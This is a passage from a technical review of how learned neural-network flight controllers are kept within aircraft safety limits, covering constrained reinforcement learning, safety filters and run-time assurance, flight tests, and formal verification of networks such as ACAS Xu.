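An earlier F-16 simulation shows how much a constraint can reduce performance. In *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the aircraft had to settle at a height of 50 to 150 feet while staying inside a narrow corridor. A standard multiplier method for handling constraints achieved a high safety rate but rarely settled at the right height. The paper's method trains controllers for a range of limits on the task cost and then picks the best limit for each situation. It was about as safe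 and settled 70 times as often, so the difficulty lay partly in the multiplier method and not only in the task.

Penalties can also make a controller less safe. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) reports that some constrained controllers for a simulated car learned to crash early, because a crash added a penalty of 1 point and ended the run, whereas driving on would have added further penalties. An aircraft controller could learn to fly into the ground for the same reason, unless engineers make the penalty for a crash larger than the total any flight could accumulate.

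### Learning the worst margin

Adding up the excess over a flight hides how serious each violation is. A flight that exceeds its angle-of-attack limit by 0.1° for 50 steps has the same total excess as one that exceeds it by 5° for a single step, though the second is far more likely to stall.

The safety Bellman equation replaces the total with the smallest margin. In the form that *CrossSafe* (2026) gives, it is

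*V*(*s*) = min { *h*(*s*), max<sub>*a*</sub> *V*(*s*′) }

where *s* is the present state, *a* the command and *s*′ the state one step later. As in the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation, *h* is the present margin and *V* the smallest margin from now on under the best commands, but here there is no disturbance.

In the pitch example without delay or turbulence, if the angle starts at 12° and is rising at 10°/s, full nose-down elevator gives margins of 3°, 2.1°, 1.4°, 0.9°, 0.6° and 0.5° at intervals of 0.1 s, after which the margin grows again. *V* is 0.5° in each of these states, because the equation carries the smallest margin back to every state that leads to it.

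To train a network on this equation, a program runs simulated flights, calculates the right-hand side from the network's own estimate for the next state, and adjusts the weights to bring the left-hand side closer to it. This method needs only a simulator that returns the next state, whereas DeepReach needs the equations of motion. Engineers can use the trained network to split the controller's task. In *Safe Score Matching* (2026), for instance, the controller maximises reward in states from which it can keep to the limits, and elsewhere minimises the worst future violation.

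There is a complication, because wrong functions can also satisfy the equation. If no state in the example has a margin below −10°, then *V* = −10 everywhere is a solution, and training that started there would never leave it. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Fisac and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by adding a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1:

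*V*(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)*h*(*s*) + *γ* min { *h*(*s*), max<sub>*a*</sub> *V*(*s*′) }

This version has a single solution, and repeated updates converge to it, but that solution is no longer the true smallest margin. It includes some of the present margin, which is never smaller than the true *V*, so any error makes the state look safer than it is. If the angle starts at 12.7° instead of 12°, it peaks at 15.2° and the true *V* is −0.2°. With steps of 0.1 s and a discount factor of 0.9, the equation gives +0.3°, which wrongly classes the state as safe. With a discount factor of 0.99, it gives −0.15°, which has the right sign.

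Engineers therefore usually move the discount factor towards 1 as training proceeds, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) confirms that the discounted equation then approaches the original one. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different equation meant to keep the boundary in the right place despite discounting. In its numerical experiments, the learned boundaries agreed closely with Hamilton-Jacobi solutions.

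A network adds errors of its own, and taking the maximum over commands tends to select estimates that are too high. Suppose ten commands all have a true value of −0.1°, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2°. The highest of the ten estimates will average about +0.2°, so the unsafe state will usually appear safe. Many training programs reduce this effect by using the lower of two networks' estimates, but the lower estimate still doesn't guarantee safety. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that these methods need many samples and that networks can lose what they learned earlier as they learn more, which makes safety hard to guarantee after limited training.

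### How often do trained controllers break the limits?

Squires and colleagues trained a simulated 7 kg drone to fly past five waypoints, using one ordinary method and four that take safety into account. With each method, the drone broke a limit in at least 10,000 training flights. When a filter replaced unsafe commands, the drone never broke a limit during training.

The test was designed so that the task conflicted with the envelope. A 10° pitch limit allows a climb of about 17 m between waypoints 100 m apart, but the next waypoint could be up to 25 m higher. Flying too fast also increased the reward. The ordinary method earned the most reward and kept breaking limits throughout training. Two of the constrained methods brought violations close to zero, but only near the end of training, and they never learned the route. A third reduced violations but earned much less reward. The fourth,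 which corrects commands using a learned estimate of violations, performed worse once the corrections began and was no safer.

Those totals are for controllers that were still learning. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) tested a finished network that controlled the throttle of a simulated F-16. The network had to keep airspeed close to a target in the last seconds of each one-minute run. Without a filter, it succeeded in all 20 runs under normal conditions, all 20 under mild stress, 18 under moderate stress and 12 under strong stress. The stress included sensor noise, delays and an aerodynamic model different from the one used in training. Beirami and Islam also narrowed the permitted speed band from 5% to 2% as the stress increased, so the disturbances do not account for all the extra failures.

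| Study | Simulated aircraft | Limits | Violations without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catak and colleagues | F-16 with wind-tunnel aerodynamics, trained from Mach 0.6 at 500 m | Angle of attack, load factor, pitch rate | Two runs not handled in the sweep with roll |
| Squires and colleagues | 7 kg drone with simplified motion | Speed of 15–20 m/s, pitch, minimum height of 400 m | At least 10,000 training flights for each method |
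| Beirami and Islam | F-16 with only airspeed and engine power changing, at about 500 ft/s | Airspeed near the target at the end of the run | 0, 0, 2 and 8 runs out of 20 as stress increased |

These results cannot be ranked against each other. The drone model lets the controller set load factor and bank angle instantly, so it has none of the overshoot that makes angle-of-attack limits difficult. The throttle model holds the F-16 in straight and level flight, where the network cannot stall it by pulling up. It also ignores any departure from the speed band before the last few seconds. The Istanbul model is the most realistic of the three, but its tests cover the fewest conditions.

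Shared benchmarks would help, but they are still scarce, according to *FALCON-S* (2026), which presents a new simulator for fixed-wing aircraft. Some studies also report measures that can miss a violation. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) ran 1,000 simulated flights from random starting conditions, with a target angle of attack of 20°, and reports the error at the end of each flight. An aircraft could overshoot the target badly during the flight and still finish with a small error.

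Tests on quadrotors show a similar conflict between safety and performance. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested controllers on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a loop beneath a ceiling, starting from 1,000 different states. Controllers trained with penalties or cost budgets either strayed far from the loop or broke through the ceiling. A quadrotor has no wing to stall, so this is weaker evidence about aircraft than the drone study.

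### Violations during training

A controller without a filter has to cross a limit before it can learn the penalty for crossing it. Training programs also vary the commands at random to find better ones, and some of the variations take the aircraft outside the envelope. Lagrange multipliers, which set the size of the penalty, do not prevent this. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out that the penalty may be too low at any stage of training, even if it would eventually settle at the right level.

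Engineers normally train the controller in simulation, because a single violation of the envelope could be fatal on a real aircraft, and then fly the finished network without further learning. In a simulator, even 10,000 violations waste nothing but computing time. They can also be useful, because a controller that never leaves the envelope in training doesn't learn how to return to it. The trained controller's behaviour in flight depends on how closely the simulator matches the aircraft.

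### From the simulator to the aircraft

Van Hamersveld's team measured their drone's aerodynamics in three flights. On the first, they used the autopilot's estimate of angle of attack and calculated a slope of 1.34 for lift coefficient against angle. On the other two, they measured the angle directly with a vane and calculated slopes of 3.11 and 2.85. A simulator based on the first flight would have given the wing less than half as much extra lift per degree of angle of attack as a simulator based on either of the other two.

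Engineers often compensate for such errors by randomly varying the simulated aircraft, so that the controller learns to fly many slightly different ones. The team varied the aircraft's parameters by up to 30%. That range would have been too narrow for a simulator based on the first flight, because 30% above 1.34 is only 1.75. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) goes further by training the controller against model errors chosen to make its task harder. In 1,000 simulated trials per configuration, this controller outperformed a conventional one.

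The drone team also had little data near the stall. They chose 25° as the angle to avoid because it was close to the largest they had measured in flight, not because they had found the stall there. Simulated flights continued up to 60°, where the team had no measurements and did not try to model the stall. A controller could learn from those flights that high angles are penalized, but not how to recover the real drone from a high angle.

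Some of the problems were unrelated to aerodynamics. In early flight tests, the network received data 10 to 20 times a second, although it had been trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second. The team says that matching the two rates was one of the keys to making the controller work in flight. On two later flights towards a simulated moving target, the drone steered away and the team stopped the attempt. They think the drone's tracking software had produced position estimates far outside anything in the training data.

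The drone later flew successfully under the network's control, which is stronger evidence that a learned controller can work on a real fixed-wing aircraft than any simulation. But the team judged the flights by whether the drone reached its target, so they did not report how often it exceeded its angle-of-attack limit.

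## Can the envelope be enforced whatever the network commands?

Engineers can keep an aircraft inside its envelope whatever a neural network commands, as long as a component they trust checks every command and can change it in time. They then have to verify that component instead of the network. The protection is only as good as the aircraft model, sensors and control surfaces it depends on. This approach has saved lives in F-16s, where it overrode human pilots, but most versions built for neural networks have flown only in simulation.

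### A trusted controller in reserve

Run-time assurance is an architecture in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller in flight and corrects or replaces its commands. The classic version is called Simplex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its main parts:

- A primary controller, which performs well but which engineers have not fully verified. It can be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot.
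- A backup controller, which continuously computes a safe command.
- A monitor, which watches for an imminent violation of a limit.
- A switch, which passes either the primary or the backup command to the aircraft.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not have to do the primary controller's job. A network might fly an interception, for example, while the backup can only roll the wings level and hold a moderate angle of attack. This narrower task makes the backup much easier to verify.

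The standards body ASTM has published F3269-21, a practice for this architecture in aircraft. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice as another route to certification for a complex function that engineers cannot prove safe before flight. The practice gives only general guidance on when to switch and leaves the thresholds to the designer.

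### When the switch has to happen

When the backup takes over, the aircraft must still be in a state from which that backup can keep it within its limits. The safe set can include states where this backup would fail, because a state belongs to the set as long as some control action would keep the aircraft within its limits.

In the pitch example without delay, an aircraft whose angle of attack is rising at 10°/s can stop the rise within 2.5° with full nose-down elevator. A backup that does this can take over as late as 12.5° and stay within the 15° limit. A gentler backup that uses half the available deceleration needs 5°, so it has to take over by 10°. At 11° the aircraft is still in the safe set, but the gentler backup can't keep it within the limit.

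The monitor also has to predict the aircraft's motion, because it checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 s, and between checks the network can command a nose-up acceleration of 20°/s². When the angle is 10.5° and rising at 10°/s, the stronger backup could still hold the peak to 13°, so a monitor that checks only the present state doesn't switch. By the next check the angle could be 11.6° and rising at 12°/s, and the lowest possible peak would be 15.2°, which is over the limit. At a rate of 10°/s, the monitor therefore has to switch by 10.3°.

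One way to look ahead is real-time reachability, which calculates, within a fixed computing time, where the aircraft could go next. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses run-time checks so that the backup doesn't have to be verified beforehand and can be a neural network too. Before carrying out a command, the computer predicts the next state and the backup's whole recovery from it. If the recovery is safe, the computer carries out the command and stores the recovery plan. If not, it rejects the command and follows the last plan it stored. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The safety proof applies to the aircraft only if the predictions are right.

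In the traditional version of Simplex, the backup keeps control permanently after taking over. That is safe, but it shuts out the network even if the danger lasted only half a second. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) hands control back to the network and retrains it on the commands that caused the switch. Its case studies include a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. In an aircraft, a network retrained this way would raise the same certification problem as any other network that learns in flight.

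Handing control back can also make the two controllers alternate rapidly. Designers can prevent this with two thresholds, for example by switching to the backup when the margin falls below 1° and back to the network only when it exceeds 3°.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch rejects the network's command completely, even if a small change would have made it safe. A safety filter can make that small change, and engineers often build one from a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the aircraft's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

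d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*

where *k* is a positive constant called the gain. The margin *h* may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left. With a gain of 2 per second, a margin of 2.5° can fall to no less than 0.34° after one second, and it never reaches zero.

For the pitch example without delay, a suitable function is

*h* = 15 − *α* − *q*²/(2*a*)

where *α* is the angle of attack, *q* is the rate at which it is rising and *a* is the available deceleration. This is the margin left after the best possible recovery, which the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation calls *V*. If *u* is the commanded pitch acceleration, then *α* changes at the rate *q* and *q* changes at the rate *u*, so

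d*h*/d*t* = −*q* − (*q*/*a*)*u*

Putting this into the filter's condition and solving for *u* gives

*u* ≤ *a*(*kh*/*q* − 1)

when the angle is rising. At *α* = 10° and *q* = 10°/s, with *a* = 20°/s² and *k* = 2 per second, *h* is 2.5° and the filter allows a pitch acceleration of at most −10°/s². If the network commands +5°/s², the filter changes it to −10. If the network commands −15, the filter leaves it alone. On the boundary, where *h* is zero, the largest permitted acceleration is −20°/s², which is exactly the full nose-down command the aircraft has available.

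The gain determines how early the filter acts. In the same state, a gain of 0.5 would require at least 17.5°/s² of nose-down acceleration, while a gain of 4 would allow any pitch acceleration up to zero. A low gain restricts the aircraft while it is still well inside the limit. Raising the gain delays the intervention, but the correction then has to be sharper and there is less room for error.

When there are several control surfaces or limits, the filter looks for a command that meets every condition and is as close as possible to the network's. If each condition is linear in the command, this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

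### Applying the filter to envelope protection

Autenrieb (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions*, applied this method to a simulated missile flying at Mach 2.7. A common form of envelope protection caps the target the control system follows, which limits where the angle of attack settles but not how far it overshoots. By the paper's aerodynamic figures, each degree of angle of attack adds nearly 5 g on this missile, so even a small overshoot matters. In the simulations, the filter prevented violations and was less restrictive than the conventional methods. The filter corrected a conventional controller, but it would treat a network's commands the same way.

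A filter that changes commands also changes how the aircraft responds. Engineers tune a flight control law so that disturbances die out quickly, but that tuning no longer holds while a filter is replacing the law's output. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) show this mathematically in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection*. They warn that the filter can reduce stability margins, and that integrators in the control law, which add up past errors, can keep building up while the filter holds the command back.

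They solve this by filtering the target instead of the command to the fins, which leaves the control law unchanged. The filter predicts the missile's response to each target using a model that includes the control law, so it accounts for overshoot. This would suit a network that sets targets for a conventional control law, like the network Catak's team trained for the F-16. It would be harder to use with a network that moves the control surfaces directly, because the filter would need a model of how the network responds.

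### Putting the limits inside the learned controller

A separate filter can interfere with a controller trained without it. Several designs from 2026 therefore build the limits into the controller or its training. All were tested only in simulation.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, built the limits into the network's last layer. If the proposed command meets every condition, the layer passes it on. Otherwise it calculates candidate commands on the edges and corners of the permitted region, discards those that break another condition, and picks the remaining one closest to the proposal.

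The network also learns how the gain should vary with the state. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the gain multiplies *h*, which is zero on the boundary. In the pitch example, the filter would still require full nose-down elevator at the boundary.

Most of their results come from a point moving around three obstacles. An ordinary network trained with penalties broke the conditions 2.7% of the time, while the new design never broke them in five training runs. The new design also followed the desired commands more closely than a conventional filter with a well-chosen fixed gain. It had no violations on a model of a fixed-wing aircraft either, but the limits in that test were virtual fences in the sky, not stall or load limits. The method requires a valid barrier function and at least one safe command in every state, which are the hardest things to establish for a real flight envelope.

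Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, used a shield, which removes unsafe commands before the controller chooses one. The controller is a table of values and not a neural network. The simulated vehicle flies at several times the speed of sound, with limits on load factor, dynamic pressure, heating and Mach number. The method works in four steps:

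1. Divide the possible combinations of altitude, speed, flight path angle and mass into about 10,000 cells, and allow 20 commands (five angles of attack, each with four throttle settings).
2. Simulate every command from one representative state in each cell, and remove those that break a limit in the next step.
3. Remove any cell with no commands left, then remove commands that lead into it. Repeat until nothing changes.
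4. Train the controller using only the remaining commands.

Step 3 makes this better than checking one step ahead because it removes commands that are harmless now but lead to a state with no safe way out.

The guarantee does not hold for every state in a cell, because the calculation checks only one representative state. Suppose a cell in the pitch example covers angles from 12° to 13° at a rate of 10°/s, and is represented by 12.5°. The calculation gives a peak of exactly 15° and keeps the cell, but an aircraft at 13° will reach 15.5°. Rastgoftar plots one recovery in which the vehicle broke no hard limit, and leaves model uncertainty to future work.

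*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* adds a correction to the network's command instead of restricting it. Sliding-mode control pushes the aircraft hard towards a chosen relationship between its tracking error and the rate at which that error changes. In simulated spin recoveries of an F-18, the network alone reached the target angle of attack first, and the combined controller followed closely. Sliding-mode control alone took 8 to 10 s longer. The combined controller also moved the control surfaces back and forth less than the network alone did. All these results come from a single training run.

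The stability proof has a gap where the network flies alone. It requires

*ζε* > *δ* + *d*

where *ε* is the strength of the correction, *δ* is the largest effect of the network's errors and *d* is the largest disturbance. The factor *ζ* is 1 when the correction is on and 0 when it is off. The design switches the correction off whenever the tracking errors are below about 3°, and the left-hand side is then zero, so the condition cannot hold. Switching the correction back on at the edge of this band may well be enough in practice, but the theorem does not prove it. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* also proves only that the aircraft converges on its target, not that it stays within its limits on the way.

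### Should the network train with the filter?

A network that trains with a safety layer can learn to propose commands that still work after the layer corrects them. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) compared this with adding the layer after training. Their simulated drone had to fly through narrow mazes, and its network learned by imitating a conventional controller that had a map.

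At each moment, the accelerations that keep the drone in mapped free space form an ellipse. The safety layer starts from the centre of the ellipse and takes ten steps towards the acceleration the network commands. A penalty that rises steeply near the edge keeps every step inside, so the layer's output is safe after any number of steps. More steps bring it closer to the best correction. Once its coefficients are set, the layer uses only additions and multiplications, so training can adjust the network through it.

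The table gives the number of flights that reached the goal, out of 108 in each case. None of these flights hit a wall.

| Training examples | Trained with the layer | Layer added after training | No layer at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 102 | 102 |

Adding the layer after training did more harm than good in these mazes when the network had the least data. In one flight, the layer stopped the drone before a bend. The drone's sensor readings then stayed the same, so the network kept commanding the same acceleration and the layer kept reducing it to zero. The network trained with the layer commanded a slightly different direction, and enough forward acceleration remained for the drone to continue.

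The advantage reversed with more data, but the reversal is weak evidence. The drone started from six positions in each maze, and every count in the table is a multiple of six, so flights that shared a maze and a training run probably tended to end the same way. If so, there were closer to 18 independent trials than 108, and the difference with 20,000 examples is 15 successes against 17. The difference with 10,000 examples, 17 against 10, is more convincing.

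Training with the layer may also make a network depend on it. When Findeisen and colleagues switched the layer off, the network trained with it on the full data reached the goal 72 times, compared with 102 for the network trained without it. When trained on 10,000 examples instead, it also hit a wall in six flights. If the layer failed on an aircraft, the remaining network might therefore be a worse controller than one trained without it.

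The best evidence for the layer comes from tests in 72 other mazes. A network trained on the least data, and without the layer, hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the layer to the same network prevented every collision. The layer even kept a completely untrained network from hitting the walls, but it couldn't supply the skill the network lacked, and the drone never reached its goal.

### What has flown

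The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began fielding in 2014, is the best-known use of run-time assurance in flight. It contains no neural network, and the pilot is the primary controller. A computer continuously predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that path is about to come too close to the ground, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

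The system tests the escape path rather than the aircraft's present path, so it acts while its backup can still recover the aircraft. It can also wait until very late, which matters to fighter pilots who fly low on purpose. Its designers' aims were, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to prevent collisions. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness over Arizona in 2016.

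These rescues show that a monitor and a simple backup can work in service. They are weaker evidence that the same approach would work with a neural network, because a trained pilot rarely flies towards the ground by mistake. A network with a systematic error could do so every time the same conditions arose, and the monitor would have to intervene far more often. The system also guards against only one danger, for which one escape manoeuvre is nearly always right.

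NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tested limits on a network's authority in the 2000s. On a modified F-15, a neural network learned in flight and added corrections to a conventional control law. A limiter restricted these corrections, and the aircraft reverted to the conventional law if they stayed at the limits for too long. The engineers had to prove only that the aircraft could tolerate the largest correction allowed, not that the network would learn correctly.

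Pilots flew the F-15 in formation with one stabilator, a moving tail surface, artificially frozen. The network generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft also tended to oscillate in roll. Limiting the network's authority prevents sudden large commands, but an aircraft can still oscillate when every command is small. The US Air Force has since flown learned controllers on the X-62A, another modified F-16, with safety pilots on board.

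In October 2022, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew a monitor that checks a network's inputs instead of its commands. The network looked for people on a landing site in pictures taken by a six-rotor drone. Torens and colleagues defined the network's operational design domain as heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10° of vertical. In twelve flights, some deliberately outside these ranges, the drone took 6,993 pictures of an airfield where mannequins stood in for people.

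The team checked the network on 587 of the pictures. It found 51% of the mannequins overall, and 87% of those in pictures taken inside the domain. With only those pictures, the share of its detections that were correct rose from 74% to 96%. The size of these gains depends on how many flights the team chose to make outside the domain. The network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside it, so an input that passes the monitor can still lead to a wrong output.

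The same kind of monitor could check whether a flight controller is operating in conditions covered by its training. Checking each input separately would miss unusual combinations. In steady flight, an aircraft needs a low angle of attack when fast and a high one when slow, so high speed with a high angle is unusual even if each is within its range. The DLR team used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between variables, to handle this problem for image properties such as brightness and contrast.

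For example, suppose speed and angle of attack have a correlation of −0.9. A state in which both are 1.5 standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 6.7. If speed is 1.5 standard deviations above average and angle of attack is 1.5 below, the distance is only 1.5.

DLR's monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so the flights did not test a switch to a backup. A later poster by Torens and Gupta, *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, proposes simulating conditions at the edges of the domain to refine its limits.

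### What the guarantee depends on

The barrier function for the pitch example contains the available deceleration, *a*. A filter that assumes 20°/s² will act too late if turbulence or damage has left the aircraft with less. The filter still works as designed, but its proof assumes a deceleration that the aircraft no longer has. Likewise, the guarantee from Findeisen and colleagues covers the drone's predicted motion but not the effect of gusts.

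False sensor data is more dangerous with a filter than with a network alone, because the filter can override the network's commands. The false angle-of-attack readings on Qantas 72 and the XL Airways A320 would cause errors in a barrier function just as they would in a learned boundary. A monitor that uses the same sensors as the network can't detect that the angle of attack is wrong.

Limits on the control surfaces can make a filter's conditions impossible to meet. The barrier function in the pitch example already accounts for them, but designers often start from the limit alone, 15 − *α*, and derive a condition on its rate of change. With a gain of 2 per second, this gives

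*q* ≤ 2(15 − *α*)

An aircraft at 0° and 30°/s just satisfies this condition, so the filter treats it as safe. To keep satisfying it, the aircraft must decelerate at 60°/s², but it can manage only 20°/s², so its angle will peak at 22.5°. Adding the elevator's limit to the quadratic program does not help, because then no command meets all the conditions. The control surfaces also take time to move. Autenrieb's missile fins can turn at 90°/s, so they need two-thirds of a second to go from one stop to the other.

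Suppose the monitor in the pitch example checks every 0.1 s and the aircraft takes another 0.2 s to respond to the backup, for a total delay of up to 0.3 s. If the network commands a nose-up acceleration of 20°/s² throughout that delay, an aircraft pitching up at 10°/s has to switch to the backup before its pitch passes 4.7° to stay within 15°. If engineers limit the network's nose-up commands to 5°/s², the switch can wait until 8.5°. Limiting a network's authority, as NASA did, therefore lets the aircraft use more of its envelope and also makes a bad command less harmful.

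A digital filter also needs to look ahead when the angle is not rising. At 14.9° with no pitch rate, the barrier condition sets no limit on *u*, but a command of 20°/s² held for 0.1 s would bring the aircraft to 15° with the angle rising at 2°/s.

The backup needs its own evidence that it works from every state in which the monitor might switch to it, including a steep bank or the beginning of a spin, and despite any fault that caused the switch. If the network and the backup share a computer, one failure can disable both.

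### Needless interventions and conflicting limits

A monitor that intervenes too readily can cause accidents. Suppose a network puts the aircraft in fatal danger once every 10,000 hours, and the monitor intervenes needlessly once every 100 hours. About 99% of its interventions are then needless. If one needless intervention in 100 led to a crash, the monitor would cause as many accidents as it could prevent. The backup therefore has to be safe in normal flight as well as in an emergency. Even a gentle recovery may be unsafe near the ground or in formation.

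Needless corrections can be common. In the drone study, the layer changed about two-fifths of the network's commands even after training on all the data, and many of those drones were not about to hit anything. The ellipse is a cautious approximation that leaves out some safe commands. Torens and colleagues describe a related problem with monitors of the operational design domain. If a network is not allowed to take over again after leaving its domain once, designers need a more reliable network or a backup that can do nearly the same job.

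Two limits can also conflict, as they do for a slow aircraft close to the ground. If the stall limit requires a pitch acceleration of −10°/s² or lower and the terrain limit requires at least −4°/s², no command meets both. If designers can compute a single safe set for all the limits, enforcing it would keep the aircraft out of such states.

Otherwise, they have to rank the limits, as Mballo and colleagues did. The ranking should consider both which limit matters more and whether breaking one would help the aircraft keep to the other. A fast aircraft that pulls slightly more than its permitted load factor may clear the hill with a strained wing, but a slow aircraft that exceeds its stalling angle loses lift and is more likely to hit the ground.

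## How can a trained network be checked before flight?

Engineers have three questions to answer before a trained network flies:

- Does the network give the right output for every input in a stated region?
- Does the aircraft stay in the safe set when the network is part of its control system?
- Does the model in these checks match the real aircraft?

Computers can now prove properties of small networks in minutes. Proofs about a network and an aircraft together are much harder, and most cover a few seconds of flight in a simplified model. Measurements on the aircraft itself are needed to show that the model is right, because neither kind of proof can do so.

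### Proving a property for every input

However many states engineers test, some in between always remain untested. Formal verification covers them all by treating the network as a set of equations. Much of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero.

Each unit is therefore either active or inactive, and in both cases its output depends linearly on its input. If the case for every unit were fixed, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula, whose highest output over a region is easy to find. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to rule out nearly all of them without checking them one by one.

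A verifier checks a network by calculating bounds on its output. Suppose an input *x* lies between −1 and 1, and a network adds the outputs of two units, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). Engineers want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove the limit. The verifier can then split the input range at zero. When *x* is positive, max(0, −*x*) is zero, and when *x* is negative, max(0, *x*) is zero. The total is therefore at most 1 in both halves, which is below the limit of 1.5.

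Many current verifiers can avoid this split by using sloping lines as bounds. Over this range, max(0, *x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and max(0, −*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves the property in one step. If the bounds are too loose to prove a property, the verifier splits a unit or the input region and tries again, a method called branch and bound.

Engineers have to write the property down before anyone can prove it. In the pitch example, they could require the network to classify every state with *α* + 0.2*r* + *r*²/40 above 15 as unsafe, and a proof would then rule out false clearances. A real aircraft rarely has such a formula. Engineers can fall back on weaker properties, such as that the estimated margin never grows as the angle of attack rises toward the stall, but a network could pass that check and still have its boundary in the wrong place.

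### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified avionics. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes in the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

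Engineers had tested an earlier form of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, pointed out that these tests could not rule out faults between the tested points. Their verifier extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems. It lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the others. Earlier verifiers had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

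These are some of the properties they checked:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (lower is better) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
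| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |
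| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | Not given |

A network can fail a property without being faulty. The researchers accepted the 35 failures in the second row because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The failure after "weak left" was a real fault, because the network's output did not match the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already revealed this mismatch, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

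The checks that finished took about ten days of computing in total. Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, proving 139 and refuting 47. Each check had a limit of 116 s, so the full set took at most six hours. Some of the gain comes from better hardware, since these tools ran on graphics processors.

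The competition also included learned safe boundaries, for control tasks with two to six state variables. A boundary passed if it excluded every state outside the limits and the controller never took the system from inside the boundary to outside it. Three tools settled all 12 checks, proving six and refuting six. The training methods of Jang and Xiao lack this step, and their guarantee holds only if their conditions are true everywhere, not just at the sampled states.

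Larger networks are still difficult to check. The best tool left 22 of 60 checks undecided on a set of image classifiers that the organisers had chosen partly because earlier attempts ran out of time. Networks for flight control can be far smaller, so this difficulty matters less for them than for a network that reads camera pictures.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Even the winning tool had one incorrect result or missing counterexample in the main part of the competition, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but an aircraft's computer rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues note that a case very close to the limit can pass or fail depending on how the computer runs the network. Engineers can allow for this by proving the property with a margin, such as 0.1°, and by running two unrelated verifiers. The organisers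 eventually want each tool to produce a proof that can be checked independently.

### Following the network and the aircraft together

A network can satisfy every property on the list and still fly the aircraft out of its envelope, because each command changes the state the network receives next. Closed-loop reachability checks the two together. The Hamilton-Jacobi calculation works backwards in time to find what the best possible controller could do. This method usually works forwards, with one particular controller:

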